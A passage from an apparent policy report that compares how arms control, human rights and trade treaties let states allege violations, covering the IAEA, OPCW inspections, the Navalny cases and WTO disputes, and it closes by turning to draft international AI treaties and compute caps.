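The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, which he said it was legally obliged to give, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran accused Western members of staying silent about the American and Israeli attacks, according to *Iran censures UN Security Council double standard on nuclear inspections* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The meeting went ahead despite Russian and Chinese objections, but it is unclear whether the Council held another procedural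 vote to allow it.

### What the referral changed

The 2006 referral had much larger consequences. Within six months the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions and tightened them over several years. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from those sanctions.

The outcome differed from 2006 mainly because the Council had changed. Russia and China let the 2006 measures pass but would now veto new ones. The war also matters, because some governments that might have supported new pressure on Iran may be reluctant to punish a country that has just been attacked. Weaker evidence doesn't explain the difference, because by 2026 Iran had done nothing to remedy the violation the Board had found a year earlier, and the agency could not account for a quantity of uranium large enough for ten bombs.

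The referral also added less than the one in 2006. On the Western view, snapback had already restored six resolutions against Iran, and the Council was already receiving Grossi's reports. But the referral gave the Council a reason to discuss Iran that did not depend on snapback, because the IAEA's Statute remained in force even if, as Russia could argue, Resolution 2231 had expired. Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) reports that Russia still rejected the legality of the October meeting.

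The referral has done little to improve inspectors' access. They visited no nuclear facility in Iran in the three months before it, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they visited one in the three months after, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The Board may have had little to do with that visit, since FDD attributes Iran's cooperation at Bushehr to pressure from Russia, which voted against the referral.

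On 13 November the agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed under military threat. When the Board met six days later, the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The inspectors' return therefore probably depends more on talks between Iran and the United States than on the Council.

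## Investigations that a state requests and an independent body carries out

The IAEA's inspectors answer to the agency, and a government that suspects another can only pass them information, which they may not follow up. Under other arrangements, a state can demand an investigation, which independent experts then carry out. The most ambitious of these is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, a short-notice inspection of one state at another's request. The convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), would carry it out. No state has requested one. Governments have instead preferred written questions, technical visits and a separate mechanism under the UN Secretary-General.

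### The challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory. It sends the request simultaneously to the OPCW's director-general and the agency's governing board, the Executive Council, and must include the information behind its suspicion. The director-general checks that the request is complete, helps the requesting state fix any gaps, and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.

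The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members agree within 12 hours to stop it. The council can stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision.

The accused state has to let the inspectors in, but it may shield sensitive equipment and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also propose other ways to show that it has complied. The inspectors report their factual findings and how well the state cooperated, including any obstruction.

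Governments still decide the outcome through the Executive Council, which reviews the report and considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an investigation. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs. A serious case can reach the UN Security Council, as Meier and Kelle (2021) note, but by then someone other than the accuser will have examined the site.

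### Who has to find the votes

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, also lets a party request an inspection. But at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the request within 96 hours.

That number settled a long dispute among the negotiators. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty, *Article IV*, some states wanted a "red-light" rule, under which inspections would proceed unless the Executive Council stopped them. Others wanted a "green-light" rule, under which an inspection would require a vote in favor, and some of them wanted a two-thirds threshold.

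The table compares the two rules. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, according to VOA. The count assumes that the accuser and the accused both have seats but do not vote.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Members able to vote | 39 | 49 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Smallest group that can decide the outcome by withholding its votes | 9, and the inspection goes ahead | 20, and it does not |
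| Result if a third support it, a third oppose it and a third abstain | Goes ahead | Does not go ahead |

Abstentions make most of the difference. Governments that want to stay out of a quarrel help the accuser under the CWC and the accused under the test-ban treaty. (The treaty says that the two states take part "without voting", which the American analysis discusses only for states without a seat. If states with seats kept their votes, blocking an inspection would take 22 members, including the accused.)

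The test-ban treaty requires 30 votes out of 51 just to send inspectors, which is a demanding threshold. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 with 19 of its 35 members in favor, a smaller share.

The CWC's rule has the opposite weakness, because it also lets poor accusations through. If it had applied to the commission Russia proposed in 2022 to investigate laboratories in Ukraine, stopping the commission would have taken the votes of 12 of the Security Council's 15 members. With Russia and the United States excluded, only France and the United Kingdom voted against it, so it would have gone ahead. Some of the ten members that abstained might have voted differently if abstaining had let the commission through, but 12 votes would still have been hard to get. A red-light rule is therefore safe only if the investigators are independent, and Russia's commission would not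 have been, because it was to be made up of 15 governments.

There is a reasonable case for the stricter rule on nuclear tests. An accusing state can base its request on data from the treaty's own network of monitoring stations, which every party can see, so it doesn't have to persuade 30 governments on its word alone. It may also use data from its own satellites and sensors, which some negotiators wanted to exclude. Seismometers can't detect a secret chemical laboratory, so a state that suspected one would find it much harder to win the votes.

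The test-ban treaty also reverses its default once inspectors are at work. After 25 days they send a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all the members vote to end it. No one has used these procedures, because the treaty is not in force. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes the body preparing the inspection system for when the treaty enters into force.

### The questions about Navalny

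The CWC has been in force since 1997, but Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, from early 2026, reports that no state has ever used its challenge inspections. Two accusations against Russia over Navalny show what governments did instead.

Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020. After his transfer to Berlin, German experts concluded that he had been poisoned with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. Germany asked the OPCW to take its own samples from him, and laboratories confirmed the result. Russia said that samples from the hospital in Omsk that first treated him contained no nerve agent. It also asked the OPCW about a technical visit to Russia, but *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) reports that Russia did not accept the agency's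 terms.

In October 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia under Article IX, which gives a state 10 days to answer (OPCW 2021). They asked what Russia had done about the poisoning, what its inquiries had found, what it would do next, and where its talks with the OPCW stood. Meier and Kelle call this the softest tool in the convention. The sponsors had framed the matter as a possible failure to enforce the ban inside Russia, which gave the government a way to cooperate without admitting to an attack.

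Russia replied two days later with 235 pages, mostly old correspondence, and its own questions for France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. For example, it asked why they were hiding the nerve agent's formula. Germany said the document answered none of the 45 states' questions. When the four governments replied, the Russian Federation (2021) called their replies "bereft of substance".

Article IX requires an answer to be sufficient to resolve the doubt, but at this stage no independent body judges whether it is. Each side could therefore say that it had replied and the other had not. The exchange produced many documents but very little new evidence.

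Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, according to PBS's *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*. Russian officials dismissed the accusation as "necro-propaganda".

The five governments said that Russia had violated both the BWC, which covers toxins, and the CWC, but they took the case only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that the CWC, unlike the BWC, has an agency that can investigate.

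This time the five governments went one step further than the 45 states had in 2021 by asking the Executive Council to obtain the clarification for them. Russia answered on 13 March, according to OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). An accusing state that finds such an answer inadequate can ask for further clarification. The Executive Council may then have the director-general appoint experts to examine the available information, which would finally put the dispute before a neutral group. In July the European Union separately imposed sanctions on six Russians involved in developing chemical weapons, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning* (2026).

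### Why nobody asked for an inspection

Russia could hardly have stopped a challenge inspection. It would have needed 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council to oppose the inspection within 12 hours. Russia has no veto at the OPCW and no seat on the Council. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that in November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes from a membership of 193.

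The accusers seem to have had more reason to worry that an inspection would find nothing, which would have let Russia claim that the OPCW had cleared it. A request for a challenge inspection has to name a specific site, and a few grams of poison can be made without a factory. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum told Meduza that the epibatidine probably came from an ordinary laboratory, where somebody could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. Meier and Kelle report similar doubts about inspecting the Novichok programme, although outsiders know a good deal about it.

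Russia could also have retaliated by demanding inspections of its accusers' sites or by leaving the convention. Meier and Kelle took the risk of withdrawal seriously in 2021, because Russia had already asked why Syria should keep working with the OPCW after losing its voting rights there.

Challenge inspections may deter states from hiding large stockpiles even if nobody requests one, because large stockpiles are hard to move and inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice. But the threat weakens each time governments say that a state has broken the convention and don't request an inspection. In the Navalny cases, they had grounds and the votes were within reach, but they didn't request an inspection, so the lack of inspections doesn't show that every state complied.

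### The OPCW's visits to Ukraine

States have been much more willing to invite the OPCW to examine evidence they hold themselves. Under Article VIII of the CWC, a party can ask the OPCW's secretariat for technical help, and Ukraine did so after its soldiers reported that Russian forces were dropping gas grenades on their positions.

The first visit concerned an incident in September 2024 in a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine handed over a grenade and soil from beside it. In November, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS, a tear gas, in both. Police can legally use CS against rioters, but the CWC bans it as a method of warfare. A second report, in February 2025, covered three incidents from the previous October and confirmed CS in grenades from Ukrainian dugouts and in soil and vegetation nearby. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance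 Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) covers the third request, which again involved samples that Ukraine already had.

The investigation Ukraine requested was an improvement on what Russia brought to the Security Council in 2022, because governments could read how independent experts had reached their results and did not have to trust Ukraine's own chemists. But the experts depended on Ukraine for the samples and had to reconstruct where the samples had come from. Russia's mission told TASS that the reports had no real basis and referred to the grenades as "alleged trophies".

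The requesting state also has some control over what others learn. The OPCW sent its first two reports to Ukraine, which asked for their publication the same day. A government that disliked the findings would presumably be slower to request publication.

None of this established who had used the gas. The Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons* points out that the first report did not name Russia. CS is so common that identifying it does little to show who threw the grenade, whereas identifying a Novichok at least narrows the list of suspects. In July 2025, Ukraine asked the director-general to help set up an independent mechanism to identify the perpetrators and organizers of the attacks (Ukraine, 2025). By the following March, the number of technical visits was still three, according to Ukraine's 2026 statement to the Executive Council.

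A formal OPCW investigation of alleged use would go further, but it requires a "specific substantiated request" from at least one party, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States publicly concluded in 2024 that Russian forces were using chemical weapons, but there was still no official investigation by that November (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

Russia has also requested a visit under the same article, asking experts to examine its claim that Ukraine uses toxic chemicals. Sputnik reported on 25 November 2026 that the visit was still under discussion. If Russia accepts the OPCW's terms this time, other governments will be able to compare its evidence with Ukraine's.

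### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General can send experts, without asking the Security Council, to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly gave him this task in Resolution 37/98 D of December 1982. At the time, the only general ban on using such weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had no inspectors. Resolution 42/37 C of 1987 confirmed that any UN member may report a suspected use to him.

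The arrangement is similar to Britain's 1969 proposal on biological weapons, but it did not need the Security Council's approval. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so its members could create the mechanism by a vote. But the Assembly cannot oblige a state to admit the experts, so they still need the consent of whoever controls the site.

UN experts made several visits during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s and confirmed the use of chemical weapons. They also investigated allegations in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992. The mechanism then went unused for two decades, until the civil war in Syria.

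In March 2013 Syria's government asked the Secretary-General to investigate an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and the United Kingdom reported other incidents that they suspected the government was responsible for. Syria had not yet joined the CWC, so the OPCW could not act on its own authority, but it lent experts to the UN. Arguments over which sites the UN team could visit lasted until August.

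The team, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, was in Damascus on 21 August when rockets carrying nerve gas hit the suburb of Ghouta. It reached the area five days later, interviewed survivors, and took samples from people, soil and rocket parts. On 16 September it reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin.

The team's mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The team did record the direction from which some of the rockets had come, and outside analysts used this to argue that government forces had fired them. Russia continued to blame the rebels. Because the team did not identify the attacker, each government could accept the finding on chemical weapons and keep its own account of who was responsible.

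The restriction may have been necessary to get the team into Syria, which would have been less likely to admit investigators who could find it responsible. But it also kept the team from assigning blame, and governments later tried to fill that gap. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW body to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The CWC's parties then voted in 2018 to give the OPCW its own attribution team, which no permanent member could veto. By March 2026 that team had produced five reports.

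Syria agreed in September 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, but the experts' report contributed little to that decision. The United States had threatened air strikes, and it settled the terms with Russia two days before the report came out.

### Evidence from willing hosts

In each case that was investigated, a government that wanted an investigation controlled the evidence or access to it. Germany had Navalny in a Berlin hospital, and Ukraine had the grenades. Syria's government was itself under suspicion, but it had asked for the UN team in order to accuse somebody else.

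This helps explain why governments use technical visits rather than challenge inspections. A state that invites experts to examine its own samples risks little, and it does not have to guess which of its opponent's sites to inspect. The experts can then show what happened to the victims, usually clearly enough that states then argue about who was responsible.

But some violations have no victims yet. A state that secretly makes weapons has no reason to invite inspectors, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could have handed over samples from the Sverdlovsk laboratory before the anthrax escaped. The Secretary-General's mechanism covers only alleged use of weapons. If a CWC party suspects that another state has a hidden factory and gets no satisfactory answer to its questions, it can request a challenge inspection, which would send inspectors there without that state's agreement.

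## Complaints between states under human rights and trade treaties, and why most go unused

Secrecy and the Security Council veto might be enough to explain why states so rarely complain under arms control treaties. Human rights and trade treaties help test this explanation because they also let one state complain about another, but much of the conduct they cover is public and no permanent member can veto a case. Even so, states are known to have brought only three complaints under the UN's human rights treaties, all in 2018, while they have brought almost 650 at the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995.

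### Three UN treaties and three complaints

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture and the racial discrimination convention each have a committee of independent experts that can receive a complaint by one party against another. Most such procedures work only if both states have accepted them beforehand, according to the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *International Supervisory Mechanisms for Human Rights*. Article 41 of the Covenant and Article 21 of the torture convention require this acceptance, while Article 11 of the racial discrimination convention applies to every party automatically.

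If the two states can't settle the matter, a conciliation commission may take it up. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, explains that this step is compulsory under the racial discrimination convention but needs both states' consent under the Covenant. The torture convention lets its committee decide whether to set up a commission. The commissions can recommend a solution but not impose one.

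No state used any of these procedures until 2018, according to BIICL, a British research institute for international law. That year the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) received two complaints from Qatar and one from Palestine. BIICL's count dates from 2022, but later accounts of these cases mention no further complaints to CERD and none under the other two treaties.

Qatar's complaints arose from a diplomatic crisis in 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and accused it of supporting terrorism. Qatar filed the complaints against Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in March 2018, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both governments objected that the convention did not cover the dispute. CERD rejected their objections in 2019 and sent the cases to conciliation, according to Debevoise (2019), the law firm that represented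 Qatar. The parties had to agree unanimously on the commissioners. If they could not, CERD would elect commissioners from among its own members, so an accused state could not stop the process by rejecting every candidate.

The governments then made peace, and the commission closed the proceedings in early 2023 without ruling on the accusations (UN News, *Resolution of ‘racism’ complaint brought by Qatar against UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2023).

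Palestine's complaint against Israel went through the full procedure and ended in a report. CERD first asked the UN's lawyers whether it had jurisdiction, then settled the question by a vote in late 2019, according to its decision. In 2021 it ruled the complaint admissible. Victims normally have to try the local courts first, but CERD waived this rule because Palestine had shown enough evidence of a general practice and policy, according to Al-Haq (2021), a Palestinian human rights organization that supported the complaint.

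CERD set up a commission in 2022 and published its report in August 2024 (UN, 2024). The commission concluded that segregation, expanding settlements, limits on building permits and home demolitions contributed to systemic discrimination against Palestinians. In its response, which the UN published as *CERD Ad hoc “Conciliation Commission” Report* (2024), Israel called the accusations "absurd and distorted" and said the process had no legal basis. Scoop's *State Of Palestine V Israel* reports that CERD later called on states to act on the recommendations.

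Palestine got independent experts to reach a conclusion about a state that rejected the process, which neither Cuba in 1997 nor Russia in 2022 managed to do. No group of governments had to vote for the conclusion, but it took six years, and Israel was free to ignore it.

### Interstate cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights can do more for a complainant. Any party to the European Convention on Human Rights can take another party to the court over any alleged breach. The court's judgments are binding, and it can award compensation. The court's *Q & A on Inter-State Cases* (2025) counts more than 30 interstate cases since the convention entered into force in 1953. The first was Greece's 1956 complaint about British conduct in Cyprus. The court's *Annual Report 2025* lists 15 as pending, 12 of which arose from conflicts, mostly those between Russia and Ukraine and between Armenia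 and Azerbaijan.

Some complainants have won large sums. The court ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus €90 million, for the relatives of 1,456 missing people and for Greek Cypriots living in an enclave in the north. It ordered Russia to pay Georgia €10 million for expelling at least 1,500 Georgians. Denmark settled a case against Turkey over the ill-treatment of a Danish prisoner in return for a payment and an expression of regret.

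A judgment does not guarantee compliance. European governments were still examining Turkey's response to the Cyprus judgment in 2025, according to Politis' *Cases Against Cyprus at Strasbourg Triple in a Year* (2026). Russia left the convention in 2022 and no longer takes part in proceedings, but the court still ruled against it in July 2025.

In most of these cases the complaining government was acting for its own people or territory. The Netherlands sued Russia over the shooting down of flight MH17, which killed many Dutch citizens, and in 2025 Slovakia sued Belgium over a Slovak man who died after an incident with Belgian police. One exception came in 1967, when Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about Greece's treatment of its own citizens soon after the army seized power there.

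### Disputes at the World Trade Organization

A WTO dispute starts when one member formally asks another for consultations. Brazil did this in July 2026 to challenge two American tariffs, one of 25 percent and one of 12.5 percent that had taken effect within the previous week. If the talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel to judge it (Xinhua, *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S*, 2026).

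The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the two countries held talks in September without success, and that the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel in November. WTO rules let an accused member block the request once. If the complainant asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees to stop it. A panel is therefore even harder to stop than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

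If the complainant wins and the loser doesn't comply, the WTO can authorize the complainant to suspend trade concessions, for example by raising its own tariffs. This remedy doesn't require the loser's cooperation, but it works only if the complainant trades enough with the loser for the tariffs to hurt.

WTO members made 631 requests for consultations from 1995 to the end of 2024, and there were 376 panels, according to WITA (2026), a trade association in Washington. Members filed 13 more requests in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), and Brazil's complaint is number 646. The International Court of Justice opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025.

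### What the busy procedures share

| Procedure | Can the accused opt out? | Known complaints | Strongest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 41 | Yes | None | Conciliation, if both agree |
| Convention against Torture, Article 21 | Yes | None | Conciliation |
| Racial discrimination convention, Article 11 | No | 3 | Recommendations |
| European Court of Human Rights | No | More than 30 since 1953 | Binding judgment and compensation |
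| World Trade Organization | No | 646 by July 2026 | Authorized trade retaliation |

The procedures in the last two rows offer a compulsory forum and a usable remedy, and most states that use them have been harmed and stand to gain from winning. Each of these features seems to matter, but none is enough by itself. The racial discrimination convention had a compulsory forum for about fifty years before anyone used it. Ukraine suffered enormous harm when the Kakhovka dam collapsed but did not complain under ENMOD, where Russia had a veto.

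Intellectual property is a good test because states can take disputes about it to two forums. An international convention on patents and trademarks has let them go to the International Court of Justice since its revision in 1967, but no state has done so. WTO members have filed 45 requests for consultations that cite the organization's own intellectual property agreement, according to Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute*. The kind of harm is much the same in both forums, so it can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that a WTO complainant can eventually get permission to retaliate, although the WTO agreement also contains more obligations that a state can breach.

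The WTO's recent experience also suggests that states complain less when the remedy is weaker. Its Appellate Body, which reviews panel rulings, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A losing state can now appeal "into the void", which leaves the ruling without legal force. WITA counts 31 such appeals. Members filed an average of 21 complaints a year from 1995 to 2024, but only eight in 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), six in 2023 and ten in 2024. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, and the number has since risen, though the blog post *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) describes the increase as modest. Brazil's decision to complain without a working appeals system also shows that governments see some value in a case they may not be able to enforce.

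### A simple calculation

All this suggests that a state complains when its expected gain is larger than its cost:

p × G > R + I + K + L

Here p is the chance that the complaint succeeds and G is what the complaining state itself would gain. The drawbacks are retaliation (R), exposed intelligence (I), counter-complaints (K) and lost goodwill (L). Legal fees also count, but are usually a smaller drawback.

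Legal fees and political risks both discourage states from filing trade complaints. Johns and Pelc (2017), in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO*, put the average legal bill for a dispute in the low millions of dollars, but they think the political risks may matter more. Japan's foreign ministry has regularly stopped the trade ministry from filing complaints against China, for fear of worsening other quarrels. African cotton producers would not even join a case against American cotton subsidies as third parties, because they feared losing aid. Bown (2005) finds evidence that the WTO system's rules and incentives particularly discourage developing countries, which may lack the money to watch for violations and pay for a case.

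Counter-complaints are common at the European Court of Human Rights. Azerbaijan lodged its first case against Armenia exactly a month after Armenia lodged one against it. Russia lodged a case against Ukraine in 2021, after Ukraine had brought a series of cases against Russia.

Only the complainant's own gain counts, which is a problem when harm is spread across many states. Suppose one violation costs a single state $20 million, and another costs 50 states $2 million each, or $100 million in total. In both cases, a complaint costs the complainant $5 million and has a 50 percent chance of ending the violation.

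The single victim expects to gain $10 million from a complaint, so it complains. The second violation is five times as harmful, and a complaint would be worth $50 million to its 50 victims as a group. But each victim expects to gain only $1 million and would have to spend $5 million to complain, so none does. Better evidence wouldn't help, because even a certain victory would bring each state only $2 million.

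Larger losses don't entirely solve the problem. Suppose each of the 50 states loses $20 million, so that any of them would complain if it were the only victim. A state that waits for another to complain gets the same $10 million benefit and pays nothing. If the states decide separately and reason alike, each will complain with a small probability, set so that complaining and waiting are equally attractive. This requires a 50 percent chance that none of the other 49 will complain. Each state therefore complains with a probability of about 1.4 percent, which leaves a 49 percent chance that nobody does. With two victims, that chance would be 25 percent. Real governments talk to each other, which should help, but each still has a reason to let another go first.

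Johns and Pelc tested this idea on 360 WTO disputes from 1995 to 2013. They start with two Canadian complaints against the United States. In 1998 Canada took 15 days to challenge an American measure that kept out Canadian trucks carrying livestock. Canada took 4,025 days, about 11 years, to challenge American corn subsidies, which lowered prices for corn growers worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair because a "peace clause" in the WTO's farming agreement protected many subsidies from challenge until the end of 2003.

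The statistical results are better evidence. When the same amount of trade was at stake, states took longer to challenge policies that hurt many countries than policies that hurt few. They were also more likely to win their challenges to the widely harmful policies. This fits the calculation, since a state that hopes another will pay for the case should file only when its own chance of winning is unusually high. The results cover only policies that a state eventually challenged, and Johns and Pelc say most trade lawyers would agree that most violations never reach the WTO.

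### Applying it to arms control

Almost all the conditions that encourage states to complain are weak in arms control. A secret weapons programme makes many countries somewhat less safe, so the benefit of exposing it is spread widely. When the suspect is a permanent member of the Security Council, or is protected by one, the chance that a complaint leads to action is close to zero. The complainant may also have to reveal how it found out. Brazil did not face this problem in its trade complaint, because the United States publishes its tariffs.

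The United States faced most of these problems over Sverdlovsk, although it had more to fear from Soviet biological weapons than most countries did. The governments that accused Russia over Navalny faced no veto at the OPCW, but they apparently doubted that an inspection would find anything, which also lowered the chance of success.

The formula is worse at explaining Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine, which had almost no chance of leading to an investigation. The obvious explanation is publicity. Even a complaint that fails gets a hearing and a place in the record, so the left side of the formula needs another term for benefits that don't depend on winning. Palestine and Cuba may also have valued publicity.

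Russia also had unusually little to lose by complaining. It had already lost the goodwill of the governments it was accusing, and much of its evidence came from captured documents rather than from a source it had to protect. States are therefore likely to complain more often about hostile governments than friendly ones, and in human rights they do. Most of the pending interstate cases in Strasbourg arose from conflicts, and all three complaints to CERD were between governments on very bad terms.

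Complaints also tend to end when relations improve, as Qatar's did. Mirzakhanyan (2025), in *Legal and Procedural Dilemmas of Interstate Withdrawal*, reports that Armenia and Azerbaijan intend to withdraw all their pending cases against each other as part of their peace talks, and that they have reportedly promised not to bring new ones. This may be a reasonable concession for peace, but it means the two governments can negotiate away cases about alleged violations against hundreds of thousands of people.

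### Other explanations for the silence

States might also leave a procedure unused because there are few violations, because the procedure deters violations, or because governments have quieter ways to resolve disputes. The table lists observations that would help tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | What independent monitors would find | What would happen if complaining became cheaper or more effective |
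|---|---|---|
| Complaining costs more than it gains | Many violations without complaints | More complaints |
| Few violations | Few violations, even with close monitoring | Little change |
| Deterrence | Few violations while the procedure applies, and more without it | No more complaints, and perhaps fewer violations |
| Quieter channels | Violations that stop after private talks | Little change |

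Human rights treaties are violated often, so a lack of violations can't explain why states rarely file complaints under them. The European Court of Human Rights delivered 914 judgments in 2025, and 816 of them found at least one violation, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026). Nearly all the court's cases come from individuals and private organizations. The only new interstate case the court lists for 2025 is Slovakia's against Belgium. Other governments could therefore see most of the violations, but they left the victims to bring their own cases. The Soviet programme rules out the same explanation for the BWC, but a lack of violations remains a plausible explanation for the Seabed Treaty.

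Deterrence is harder to test, because a violation that a state decided against leaves little trace. If deterrence were the main reason for disuse, though, one would expect the strongest procedures to be the quietest, since they threaten violators most. The opposite is true of the procedures compared here. The WTO has the most useful remedy and by far the most complaints, while the UN committees can only recommend and have almost none. (Trade also gives governments many more occasions to quarrel, so the comparison is rough.)

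States choose whether to accept the complaints procedure in Article 41 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets states that have accepted it bring complaints against each other. Researchers could test whether the risk of a complaint deters violations by checking whether a government's conduct improves after it accepts. Comparing states that accepted with states that refused would be misleading, because governments that expect to behave well have less reason to refuse. Official records would be even better evidence if they showed that planners dropped a banned project because they feared a complaint.

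The case for quieter channels is strongest in trade. WTO members often raise a "trade concern" in a committee without starting a dispute. The committee on food safety and animal and plant health dealt with 78 issues at a single meeting in November 2026 (Whitworth, 2026, *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting*). That is six times the number of formal disputes in all of 2025.

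It is less clear how well this works. Members raised 241 concerns in the WTO's main council on goods between 1995 and May 2026. The governments that raised them have reported 46 as resolved and 39 as partly resolved, or 35 percent together, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). The rest were unresolved or had no reported outcome. The complaining governments have no obvious reason to exaggerate their success, so the figure is probably a fair minimum. But most of the issues at the food safety meeting had come up before, which suggests that many concerns are raised repeatedly.

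Some private talks at the WTO may also succeed because governments have more reason to compromise when they know that failure could lead to a formal complaint and a panel. If so, the number of complaints understates the procedure's effect.

If states leave complaint procedures in arms control treaties unused because quieter channels work, there should be cases in which private talks resolved a suspicion. Consultations under the Seabed Treaty may have resolved some. Private talks over Sverdlovsk failed, and the United States still didn't complain to the Security Council. The best of the proposed explanations is that it expected to lose more than it would gain by complaining.

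### When no single state has enough to gain

States can respond to widely shared harm by complaining as a group. The four governments that filed complaints against Greece in Strasbourg in 1967 shared the work and the diplomatic damage, and Greece could not easily punish all of them. The 45 states that questioned Russia about Navalny in 2021 had the same advantage. A group still needs an organizer, and each state can hope that others will complain without its help.

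Private companies make it easier for governments to bring trade disputes. Brutger argues in *Litigation for Sale* that firms tell governments which cases are strong and valuable, and contribute to the legal work. This help also steers governments towards violations that hurt a well-organized industry. A steel exporter has a reason to pay for lawyers, but it's hard to think of a company that would gain as directly from exposing a secret weapons laboratory.

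The remaining possibility is to give the job to an international body. Johns (2017), in *The Design of Enforcement*, argues that private parties can enforce rules well when the benefits go mainly to whoever brings the case, as with compensation for a seized investment. When the benefits are spread out, as with a cleaner environment, individuals and governments both wait for others to act, so a central body has to be able to bring cases. Litigation in the European Union's top court fits this pattern, since the EU itself is more likely to enforce laws whose benefits are widely shared, while governments and private parties are more likely to enforce those with concentrated benefits.

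If a central body accuses a state, that state may stop cooperating or leave, and this risk already makes the IAEA's Board cautious. But an agency with a duty to report violations can act without first being harmed by one.

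## What draft AI treaties say about who can allege a violation

No binding AI agreement with a verification agency appears to exist as of December 2026. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls a convention adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024 the first legally binding international treaty on AI. That convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a system may be. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). China says the organization will promote cooperation and global governance, but this stated aim does not include inspections (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*,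 2026). The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were also moving apart that summer (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

For now, the choice between a complaint clause and an agency referral exists only in draft treaties. Several of these cover computer chips and training limits in great detail, but they vary a lot in how clearly they specify who may accuse a government of a violation.

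### Drafts without a clear trigger

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains the draft treaty closest to the arms control treaties of the 1970s. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, and regulate those above 10^21. Each party would have to monitor AI development and report to the Security Council any "individual or group" it suspects of developing highly dangerous AI.

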